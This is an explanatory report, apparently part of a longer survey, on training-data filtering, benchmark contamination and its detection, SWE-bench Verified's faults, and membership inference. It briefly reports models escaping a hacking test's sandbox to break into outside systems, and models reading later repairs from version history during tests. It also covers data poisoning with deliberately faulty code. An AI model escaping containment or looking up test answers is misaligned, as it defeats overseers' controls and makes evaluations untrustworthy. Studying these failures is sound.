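There is also reason to expect some rankings to change. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions of it. For models with 15 million parameters, four of the filtered versions stayed ahead of the raw text. For models with 330 million or more, the raw text overtook all five after enough repeated passes, probably because the filters had left too little to learn from. These larger models even improved when the researchers added pages with their words in random order, which a human rater would call worthless.

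By extrapolation, raw text could become the best choice for a pool of 240 trillion tokens at a budget of about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 17,000 times what a trillion-parameter model would need for one pass through the running corpus. The exact figure is unreliable because the largest pool in the experiments had 10 billion tokens. But the best filter depends on the training budget, so a filter chosen in a small comparison can be too strict for the final model.

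### A worked case: rewriting the web

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared training runs to find out what makes synthetic text useful. They had language models rewrite web pages, and varied the instructions, the model doing the rewriting, and the source pages. For each version, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, normally half rewritten text and half original pages with high FineWeb-Edu scores, and averaged its results on 12 tests.

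| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Web text only** | |
| DCLM | 13.77 |
| FineWeb pages with high educational scores | 11.82 |
| FineWeb pages with low educational scores | 8.83 |
| **Different instructions, same rewriter (1 billion parameters)** | |
| Rewrite as a mathematics problem | 15.31 |
| Rewrite as a table with a question | 14.83 |
| Rewrite in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
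| **Different rewriters, mathematics instructions** | |
| 270 million parameters | 13.80 |
| 27 billion parameters | 14.76 |
| **Different source pages, tutorial instructions** | |
| Pages with high educational scores | 14.30 |
| Pages with low educational scores | 12.99 |

The instructions made a difference of more than two points, but making the rewriter larger than a billion parameters did not help. The variation between seeds was 0.16 to 0.49 points in a separate set of 72 training runs, so the 27-billion-parameter rewriter was not clearly worse than the one-billion-parameter rewriter, but there is no sign that it was better. Niklaus and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a larger model, with 6.2 billion parameters, on the rewritten text. Even rewritten low-scoring pages were useful, since replacing half of the high-scoring pages with them raised the average from 11.82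 to 12.99.

The averages hide large differences between tests. Compared with DCLM, text rewritten as tables raised the score on a reading-comprehension test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on a common-sense test from 9.25 to 7.66. With 12 tests, the reading result alone adds about 1.6 points to the average, so a different set of tests could have changed which corpus scored highest. Niklaus and colleagues therefore warn against confusing general quality with a match between the formats of the training text and the tests.

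Niklaus and colleagues also examined the text itself. Of 1,000 mathematics problems written by the model Qwen 3, all had a separate problem and solution. Only 68% of those written by SmolLM2, a model of the same size, had a complete solution. Yet SmolLM2's text gave the higher average score across the four new formats, 16.55 against 14.49, although someone judging the text would probably have chosen Qwen 3's. The researchers think SmolLM2's text did better because it was more varied. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs began with the same word. This is plausible, but SmolLM2's own training also included rewriting, and the two models' outputs differ in other ways.

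### Faulty text that passes

A filter that looks only at form will pass well-formed errors. The clearest example is the deliberately faulty code from Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues report in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that the filters for StarCoder2, a public code model, kept 93.6% of this code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Filtering reduced the share of audited samples with defects only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

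A computer could parse nearly all of Poison Fountain's code. One sample swaps the instructions for handling missing data with those for data that is present. A person has to understand the program's purpose to notice the mistake.

Classifiers for ordinary text did no better. A FineWeb-Edu classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 average for real FineWeb pages. DCLM's classifier would have kept 42.6% of it, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from a raw crawl. Asking a stronger language model to look for the errors may not solve the problem. Six such models had agreement scores with the human auditors of between 0.16 and 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the auditors themselves.

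Zhang and colleagues show that this material is inaccurate, but they did not train models on it, so they do not show how much harm it does in training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* points out that false text that looks just like good text could be harmful in a way that obvious junk is not, so the experiments with shuffled words offer little reassurance here.

### What filters remove

A filter can also throw away good text, and it may do so more often for some subjects or groups of people than for others. Stranisci and colleagues took sentences from about 100,000 English web documents and ran four filters that developers use against toxic or sexual content, two of them word lists and two classifiers. They then looked at the sentences that at least one filter flagged.

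A list of sexual terms used to build the public corpus C4 flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged fewer of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%) than of those that mentioned cisgender people (5.7%). For sentences that mentioned Central Americans, the list of sexual terms flagged 99.3%, while one classifier flagged 0.4%.

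These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they do not show how much of all text about each group the filters would remove. The figures could be the same even if the filters flagged only a thousand of a million sentences that mention transgender people. They do show that the choice of filter affects which groups lose text.

The two students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged, which suggests that many removals are mistakes. The figure probably does not apply to flagged text in general, because the researchers chose the 500 sentences to include many on which automated systems disagreed. A developer could measure the effect on its own corpus more directly by counting mentions of each group before and after filtering and reading a sample of the removed text.

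### What a developer should report

Text that is good for one purpose can be poor for another, so no single number can show that a corpus is good. A developer needs to name the purpose and provide evidence that the corpus is good for it.

A developer that claims its text is accurate should have reviewers check a random sample of the final training mix, and should publish the reviewers' instructions, how often they agreed with each other, and the error rate for each language and type of source. A classifier score cannot replace this check. If the developer relies on a classifier, readers need to know what reference text or ratings it was trained on, the threshold used, and what share of each language, subject and group it removed.

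A developer who claims that a corpus is useful for training should state which corpora it compared, the size of the models, the number of tokens and seeds, and whether it tuned the learning rate separately for each corpus. It should also report the result of every test, not only the average, and say whether it checked the training text for the test questions (see the next section). For example, instead of "our data is better than DCLM", Niklaus and colleagues could say that mixing the best version of the dataset they released half and half with high-scoring web pages raised a 1.2-billion-parameter model's average on 12 English tests by 3.4 points over DCLM. They could add that DCLM remained slightly ahead on two tests of common sense.

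## How can one tell whether test questions leaked into training data?

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, to compare both training corpora and finished models. Most benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a web crawl, and a model trained on them may score well by recalling the answers. Researchers call this contamination. A developer can search the corpus for the questions, but an outsider without access to it has to look for traces of them in the model's answers or probabilities.

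### Searching for shared text

The usual check looks for runs of words that a training document shares with a test question. A program first normalises both texts, for example by converting them to lower case and stripping the punctuation. It then cuts the question into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words. A 13-gram check of a 28-word question looks for 16 runs: words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on. If any of them occurs in a document, the program flags the match, and the developer can remove the document. A searchable index makes this check possible for a whole corpus, and Infini-gram mini used one to find many benchmark questions in web crawls.

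Developers disagree about how long a run should be. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, compiled the rules that developers disclosed for nine model releases. The developers of GPT-3 and Olmo 3 used 13-grams, DeepSeek used 10-grams for its R1 model, and OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. An invented question shows how these rules differ:

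*Mix 400 grams of rye flour with 300 grams of water and leave the dough overnight. How many grams of flour are in 2,100 grams of this dough?*

The answer is 1,200. Suppose that three documents in the running corpus resemble this question.

| Document | Longest shared run | 13-gram | 10-gram | 50 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rye bread recipe, which includes the first sentence word for word | 16 words, about 80 characters | Flag | Flag | Flag |
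| A forum post: "Mix 400 g of rye flour with 300 g of water and leave the dough overnight. How many grams of flour does 2,100 g of dough contain? 1,200." | 12 words, about 60 characters | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| A worksheet: "A dough has 4 parts rye flour to 3 parts water. What weight of flour is in 2.1 kilos of it? 1.2 kilos." | 2 words | No flag | No flag | No flag |

The recipe is a false alarm because it does not give the answer, and anyone who takes the test sees the sentence anyway. The forum post is a real leak, but the 13-gram rule misses it because somebody shortened "grams" to "g" and reworded the ending. The worksheet gives away the whole problem, but all three rules miss it. Requiring a shorter run of matching words would catch more edited copies but would also flag more stock phrases. A question of fewer than 13 words contains no 13-gram, so the rule needs a special case for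 it.

False alarms like the recipe also occur in practice. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ran a 13-gram check for 12 benchmarks on samples of up to a million documents from four public corpora. The check flagged under 0.3% of the questions in every sample for nine of the benchmarks, but it flagged 11.25% of BoolQ's questions in the sample from FineWeb-Edu. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage and asks for a yes or a no, so finding the passage in a corpus does not reveal the answer. The matches for SciQ, a science test (4.9%), and MMLU, a general knowledge test (1.4%), could be real leaks. A full corpus would produce more matches, because questions missing from a sample could appear in the remaining documents.

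### The same question in other words

The worksheet is an example of what Spiesberger and colleagues call a semantic duplicate, a training example with different wording that teaches a model enough to solve the test question. They could search Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates because its developers published the data. They examined a random 1% of the pretraining and mid-training text and all the post-training data for the instruction-following model.

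An embedding model first turned every text and every test question into a vector representing its meaning. For two coding benchmarks, the researchers then took the 0.1% of texts closest to each question and selected 100 of them from each of five datasets. The language model Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each selected text was a duplicate of the question, and a stronger model rechecked those it labeled as duplicates.

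| Benchmark | Type of question | Found in Olmo 3's data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python exercises | Semantic duplicates of every question |
| CodeForces | Competitive programming | Semantic duplicates of 76% of questions |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of questions |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | No duplicates |

The exact copies of ZebraLogic were a mistake in the reinforcement-learning data, which the Olmo team has since fixed.

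The judge's errors can push these figures up or down. On pairs the researchers had labelled by hand, it missed up to 30% of the duplicates in which the test question was a special case of a harder training problem, so Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds. But it also accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs, and a single wrong match among hundreds is enough to count a question as duplicated. False matches hardly matter for MBPP, where about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far more than errors alone would produce. The CodeForces figure is less certain because its problems had only a few duplicates each on average, and the result depends more on the second check.

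The definition is also broad enough to include different problems solved by the same algorithm, which made up 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs. For example, one MBPP question asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string, and its duplicate asks for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. Some people would call training on such a duplicate a leak, while others would consider it an ordinary way to learn programming.

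Standard checks find few of these duplicates. The 13-gram rule caught 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs, and the 50-character rule caught 6.5% and 0.3%. Together, all the methods tested caught 10.9% and 0.6%. The rules would probably catch more in raw data, because the Olmo team had already removed some overlapping text. To build a better filter, Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate the judge. On test sets that the judge had labelled, these models found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP duplicates, with few false alarms.

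### What training on duplicates does to scores

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. In the table, the first number is accuracy on the half whose duplicates were used in training, and the second is accuracy on the other half.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
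|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% overall | 37% overall | 46% overall |
| Exact copies | 88%, 87% | 48%, 43% | 63%, 49% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86–88%, 86–88% | 28–39%, 28–37% | 55%, 54% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 65–69% overall | 23% overall | 49% overall |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on questions it had never seen in any form, so it had learned to solve this kind of murder mystery and had not simply memorised answers. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the model did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles. That is weak evidence, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles with or without the extra training. The training examples also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and the gains were smaller when a weaker model wrote the solutions, so some of the improvement came from imitating a better solver.

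The other two benchmarks gave different results. Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and one version made the model worse. On MBPP, they helped with both halves and also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate coding test, from 55% to 67%. This suggests that the model improved at programming in general rather than just on MBPP.

A final experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. From the MBPP results, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, including four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained without duplicates. This rate of duplication was realistic for a single question but perhaps not for the whole benchmark,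 because murder mysteries made up 5% of the examples and the real Olmo data contained none. For Olmo 3, the gap was partly because the model trained without duplicates got worse in the second half of training.

These results suggest that a model's benchmark score can overstate its general ability even after a thorough overlap check. They do not show how large the overstatement is for leading models, because nobody outside the companies can search the training data.

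### Filters that concentrate test questions

A quality filter can make contamination worse. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 web documents and scored all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers. The classifier used for the DCLM corpus placed every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in the top 5%.

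If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, all 25 of those questions remain, and their share rises twentyfold, from 25 in 100,000 to 25 in 5,000. A developer who fills a fixed training budget from the filtered text will therefore show them to the model about 20 times as often.

This is probably because developers trained the DCLM classifier to prefer text that resembles instructions with answers and popular explanations, and exam questions have the same form. The team's own classifier, which looks for accurate and well-written text in general, did not rank the questions especially high. The twentyfold figure comes from these rankings, not from a training run. It may also overstate the effect on real leaks, because each hidden question was a separate document, while a leaked question may be in the middle of a long page.

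Godey and colleagues found 1% of MMLU questions word for word in the data for OLMo-1 and 24% in the data for OLMo-2, which its developers had filtered with the DCLM classifier. Some matches were false positives, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" The two corpora differ in other ways, so the filter may explain only part of the increase. Models from several developers scored about 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the questions found in the OLMo-2 data than on the rest. This could mean that the same questions leaked into many corpora, or that questions that circulate on the web are easier.

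The team did not remove test questions from its training data, reasoning that its models would have to compete with others whose developers might not have removed them either.

### Leaks through synthetic data

A model used to write training text can also leak test questions into that text. If it learned a benchmark during its own training, it may produce close variants of the questions, which an n-gram check will probably miss.

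In *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, Mehta (2026) proposes checking synthetic data at four levels. The first uses the probabilities a model assigns to the test questions, a method the next section explains. The second looks for clusters of synthetic text close in meaning to the questions, and the third compares the steps in worked solutions. The fourth compares a model's scores on original and reworded questions. Mehta planted four kinds of contamination based on 450 questions and measured each method's F1 score, which is 1 for a method with no misses or false alarms.

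| Planted text | 13-gram check | Embedding search with GPT-4 as judge | Four-level check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact questions | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrases | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Similar problems | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Similar reasoning | 0.21 | Not reported | 0.65 |

Mehta's abstract reports a 26.5% improvement for similar problems, but that comparison excludes the strongest competing method in the paper's results, against which the gain is 20.5 points. It is also doubtful whether similar problems should count as leaks. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, similar texts that were not duplicates did not raise scores, so deleting everything flagged at this level might remove useful text without making the benchmark more reliable.

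### Does the model prefer the published order?

Outsiders cannot search a private corpus, but they can test a model for signs that it was trained on a benchmark file. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) introduced a test that relies on the order of the questions. If the order in the published file is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than other orders. A model that was trained on the file may do so because it has learned which question follows which.

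The tester joins the questions in their published order and computes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. The tester then shuffles the questions at random m times and repeats the calculation for each shuffle. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (m + 1)

Suppose the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of the 99 shuffles, so p is 1/100. If the model never saw the file, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to rank first, so this result would occur by chance in 1% of tests. The p-value is not the probability that the model never saw the file, and it doesn't estimate how much any leak raised the model's score.

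*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the test to small open models with a strict threshold of 0.001. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma failed it on several multilingual benchmarks, including XQuAD. The test assumes that the published order of the questions is arbitrary, but XQuAD has several questions about each paragraph. Shuffling the questions individually separates the related ones, so even a model that never saw the benchmark may assign a higher probability to the published order.

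The test's main weakness is that it misses most other leaks. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that it cannot detect paraphrases, questions stored in a different format or questions that leaked one at a time. The test also needs the probability of the whole text, so it does not work on a model that only returns replies.

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately contaminated two models that take both images and text by fine-tuning them on the questions of two benchmarks. The order test did not reliably identify the contaminated versions. One likely reason is that fine-tuning programs normally shuffle their examples, so the models would never have seen the published order. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that later training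 in reasoning can also weaken the signals that most detection methods rely on.

### Comparing scores on fresh questions

One test needs only a model's answers, so it can be run on any model. The tester writes new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the published ones. A model that does much worse on the new questions was probably trained on the published ones. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems designed to match GSM8K. As *CleanScore* (2026) recounts, accuracy fell by up to 8% for some model families and hardly at all for others.

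It is difficult to make the original and paraphrased questions equally hard. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending for a text, paraphrasing the questions lowered the scores of clean models by about 21 percentage points. A tester who did not know this would conclude that even clean models were contaminated. *CleanScore* therefore corrects for the gap that clean models show. Its evaluation reanalysed 74 models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned with known kinds of contamination. The corrected gap was 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions and about minus 1 point for models trained only on the legitimate practice set.

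The correction did not help when the paraphrased questions had leaked instead of the originals. The gap then became minus 9 points, because the leak had raised the models' scores on the supposedly fresh questions. Someone who checked only for a positive gap would have missed the leak.

Park and colleagues did not need a clean comparison model because they made the new questions easier. They used an image generator to change the picture so that a different answer became correct, for example by putting a new speed limit on a road sign. They then discarded questions that were no longer clear, which left fewer than a third of those in MMStar, one of the two benchmarks.

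| Model | Original MMStar questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5, clean | 38% | 69% |
| LLaVA-v1.5, after one pass through the test | 53% | 44% |
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 62% | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL, after three passes through the test | 99% | 56% |

The clean models did better on the altered questions, which were easier, and the contaminated models did worse. But all the contaminated models had recently trained on the entire benchmark. A model that saw a few of the questions early in pretraining might still do better on the altered set, and the test would miss the contamination.

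Finding no gap is generally poor evidence that a model is uncontaminated. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) notes that nobody knows how much contamination these comparisons can detect. It also points out that if every model has memorised a benchmark to a similar degree, all the scores are too high but their order stays the same. A buyer who only wants the best of five models may therefore have less to worry about than a safety assessor who needs to know whether a model can do a particular task.

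### Comparing questions from before and after a cutoff

Some benchmarks use questions with known publication dates, such as programming contest problems. A tester can compare a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists unusually high scores on older questions as a sign of contamination.

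Comparing a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff assumes that the questions did not become harder. Suppose a model with a March cutoff solves 60% of the earlier questions and 45% of the later ones. Leakage could explain the drop, but so could harder questions after March. Testing a second model with a September cutoff would help separate the two explanations. If the second model's accuracy drops in September instead of March, leakage is the more likely cause. If both models' accuracy drops in March, the questions probably became harder.

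A question with a recent date is not always new, because contest organisers sometimes reuse old problems. Developers also keep adding recent data, which leaves fewer questions that a model cannot have seen. For GPT-6 Astra, whose data runs to August 2026, only questions written since then would be safely new. Some benchmarks regularly add new questions for this reason, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, classes this as a way to prevent contamination, not detect it.

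### Which safeguard fails against which leak

No single safeguard protects a benchmark from every kind of leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks into five types by the safeguard each one bypasses.

| Type of leak | What reached the model | Safeguard it defeats | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, in any wording | Overlap checks, if the wording changed | Keeping the test private |
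| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the question | Keeping the test private | Controlling which sources enter the corpus, or asking questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | Later news of the outcome that the question asks about | Controlling the original sources | Asking about outcomes still unknown at the cutoff |
| Distributional | Many other questions with the same pattern | Writing new questions after the cutoff | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details, and reporting the change in score |
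| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Every control on training data | Isolating the test environment and reading the logs |

HellaSwag shows how a derivative leak happens. Many of its questions come from the advice site WikiHow. Godey and colleagues found the end of the prompt and the correct continuation word for word in OLMo-2's training data for 19% of those questions. Keeping HellaSwag secret would not have prevented this, because WikiHow's pages are on the open web.

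Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models escaped from a hacking test's environment and broke into outside systems.

The five types are less clear in practice than in their definitions. Two people from outside the team used a questionnaire based on them to assess 41 model reports and evaluation papers, and they often disagreed, with a median agreement beyond chance of only 0.21. No document addressed all five types.

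### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether a model can repair real software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the code so that a set of automatic tests passes. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after people had checked the tasks, and stopped relying on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

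One problem was that some tests rejected correct solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, which were 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had this fault, or about 82 tasks and 16% of the whole benchmark.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the problems in training. The projects and their original repairs are public, so model developers could have collected the code and the discussions around it without downloading the benchmark.

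Leaked tasks and faulty tests make each other worse. Suppose a test accepts a repair only if the new function has a particular name, which the task never mentions. A good programmer will probably fail, while a model that has memorized the original repair can pass. A pass on such a task is better evidence of memory than of skill, and a failure is weak evidence about either. Removing the leaked tasks or correcting the tests would fix only one of the two faults.

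Tasks of this kind can also have acquired leaks. Angulo and colleagues report that some test environments included the project's version history, which contained the later repair, so a model could look up the answer while it worked. Scores fell when testers blocked access to the later changes.

Epoch AI, which runs 484 of the tasks on its own systems, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

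## Can a finished model reveal what it was trained on?

Outsiders can look for traces of any text in a model, not only test questions. Training improves a model's predictions on text similar to its training data, but usually slightly more on the exact texts it was trained on. Membership inference uses this difference to distinguish texts in the training data (members) from other texts (non-members).

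Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, measured how the difference grows with repetition. They took 111 Wikipedia passages newer than the model GPT-Neo-1.3B, trained the model further on 56 of them and held back the other 55. They then compared the two groups' average loss per token. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The gap between the groups was 0.040 before the extra training, 0.939 after eight passes and 2.625 after sixteen. A gap of 2.625 means that the model gave a typical token in the trained passages about 14 times the probability of one in the held-back passages. Some of the late growth came from the model getting worse at predicting the held-back passages.

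In pretraining, a document may appear once among ten billion others, and it then leaves a much fainter trace than a short passage from a set of 56 that the model was trained on sixteen times.

### Three ways to score a text

Most methods start from the probability that the model gives to each token of the text, as *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) notes. Suppose the novelist wants to test the sentence "The dough slept until Tuesday" from her book, and each word is one token. These probabilities are invented:

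| Word | Suspect model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dough | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| slept | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| until | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Tuesday | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The simplest score is perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

The suspect model's five probabilities multiply to 0.00001, so the average loss is 2.30 and the perplexity is 10. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A low perplexity suggests that the text was in the training data, but a good model also predicts clichés and standard phrases well in texts it never saw. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) lists such false positives as the method's main weakness.

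Min-K% looks only at the least probable k per cent of the tokens, because an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words that the model did not expect. If S is the set of those tokens, the score is

Min-K% = (1/|S|) × Σ ln pᵢ, for the tokens i in S

Researchers often set k to 20, but for such a short sentence 40 makes more sense. The two least probable words are "slept" and "Tuesday", so the score is (ln 0.01 + ln 0.02) / 2 = −4.26. A score closer to zero suggests that the sentence was in the training data.

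Another approach is to divide the probability that the suspect model gives to the whole text by the probability from a reference model:

ratio = P(text, suspect model) / P(text, reference model)

Here the ratio is 32, and a factor of ten comes from "slept" alone. A cliché would not score highly, because both models would predict it well. But the ratio may be high only because the suspect model is better at predicting fiction. The reference model may also have trained on the book, which is hard to rule out (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, 2025). Another method takes less computation and needs no second model. It divides the log-probability by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, which corrects for repetitive text (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference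 in Targeted Data Extraction*, 2025).

A perplexity of 10 or a ratio of 32 means little without a threshold, which the tester has to set using texts that the model was not trained on.

### Training models with and without the text

The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, works out what score to expect for each text individually. The tester trains many reference models on data like the suspect model's, half of them with the text and half without it. The tester then measures each model's loss on the text and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the rest. The score is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the suspect model's loss:

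LiRA score = p_in(loss) / p_out(loss)

Suppose the models trained with the novelist's sentence have an average loss of 2.3 on it, the models trained without it average 2.6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. The suspect model's loss of 2.3 is then about three times as likely if that model trained on the sentence as if it did not.

Training many reference models is expensive, and until 2025 nobody had tried it on language models at a realistic scale. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on text from C4. The largest training sets had over 20 billion tokens. For each experiment they fixed a pool of documents and trained every model on a random half of it, so they could test every document in the pool with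 one set of 128 reference models. Because the split was random, members and non-members did not differ systematically in any other way.

They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a random member gets a more suspicious score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. These results are for models that read each document once, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter:

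| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every model size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at all sizes and could not fully explain the variation. Using more reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

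Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were members and 287 were not. Half of the whole pool were members. Even for the easiest of the 713 to extract, someone would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to produce the next 50 tokens word for word. Membership inference can therefore pick up signs of training on documents that the model is very unlikely to reproduce.

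An outsider normally can't run LiRA on a leading model, because that would require training a hundred or more similar models on similar data. LiRA's results are more useful as a rough upper limit on what scores that need less compute could achieve in the same conditions.

### Why the false-positive rate matters more than AUC

AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use to accuse a developer. Two tests with the same AUC of 0.7 can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose one test scores 40% of members higher than any non-member and cannot distinguish the rest. At a threshold that wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand, it catches 40% of members. The other test scores members slightly higher on average, so that the scores of members and non-members form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. At the same false-positive rate, it catches less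 than 1% of members.

As with any classifier, most flags can be wrong when members are rare. Suppose a publisher checks 100,000 articles, of which 1,000 were in the training data. A test that catches 13% of members and wrongly flags 5% of non-members would flag 130 members and 4,950 non-members, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. These rates are realistic, since Ke and colleagues got almost exactly the same ones using perplexity on Wikipedia text with a 12-billion-parameter model.

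### When the trace is stronger

A document of 1,000 tokens is a ten-billionth of the running corpus. If it appears once in training, it has only a tiny effect on the model, and later documents can partly overwrite that effect. The model may also learn much the same thing from other documents, such as a copy with a different header. Such copies blur the distinction between texts inside and outside the corpus, because a text outside it can be nearly identical to one inside it.

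Membership inference separates members from non-members better overall when a model has trained on the same text more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained one model on a full dataset once and an identical model on half the dataset twice, so that both read the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. Another model's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. However, with the threshold set for very few false positives, extra passes did not increase the share of members caught and sometimes reduced it. The effect of repetition matters in practice because developers repeat the pages they consider best, up to seven times in the case of Olmo 3.

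Documents used late in training were easier to detect, and the most detectable documents tended to be long. When the amount of training data was fixed, larger models were also easier to test. The table above shows no such trend, possibly because the larger models in it were also trained on more data.

Fine-tuning data meets several of these conditions because the dataset is small, the model may train on it several times, and it comes last in training. Averaging the loss over a whole text can still hide evidence that the text was in the training data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that only scattered positions in a text carry memorised content, while rare words at about 2% of positions produce large swings in loss that dominate the average. It recommends looking for evidence in short windows instead.

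### Old members and new non-members

Early results looked much better than LiRA's, partly because researchers tested their methods in a flawed way. They did not know what was in most models' training data, so they used dates to separate members from non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark from 2023, treats Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages about events after the models' release as non-members. Researchers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for several methods on such benchmarks.

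But old and new pages differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. A page that mentions a 2023 election is obviously new, and a method can score well just by detecting such differences. Al Sahili and colleagues report that Meeus and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a classifier that looked only at which words a text contained. It separated members from non-members almost perfectly without using the model. In the same year, Duan and colleagues took members from the training portion of a single collection, the Pile, and non-members from its test portion. Most methods then did little better than guessing.

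Ke and colleagues ran the same scores on both kinds of benchmark, which shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. The table gives their results for Wikipedia text and the model Pythia-12B. Their own score takes the loss and subtracts half of the model's uncertainty about each token, so that predictable text looks less like training data.

| Score | AUC, split by date | AUC, same collection | Members caught, split by date | Members caught, same collection |
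|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.658 | 0.562 | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| Min-K% | 0.693 | 0.575 | 19.9% | 12.2% |
| Ke and colleagues' score | 0.708 | 0.590 | 21.2% | 12.3% |

The last two columns use a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of non-members. The newer scores seem to detect far more members than perplexity does when the groups are split by date, but that advantage disappears when both groups come from the same collection. The two benchmarks also use passages of different lengths, so dates may not explain the whole difference.

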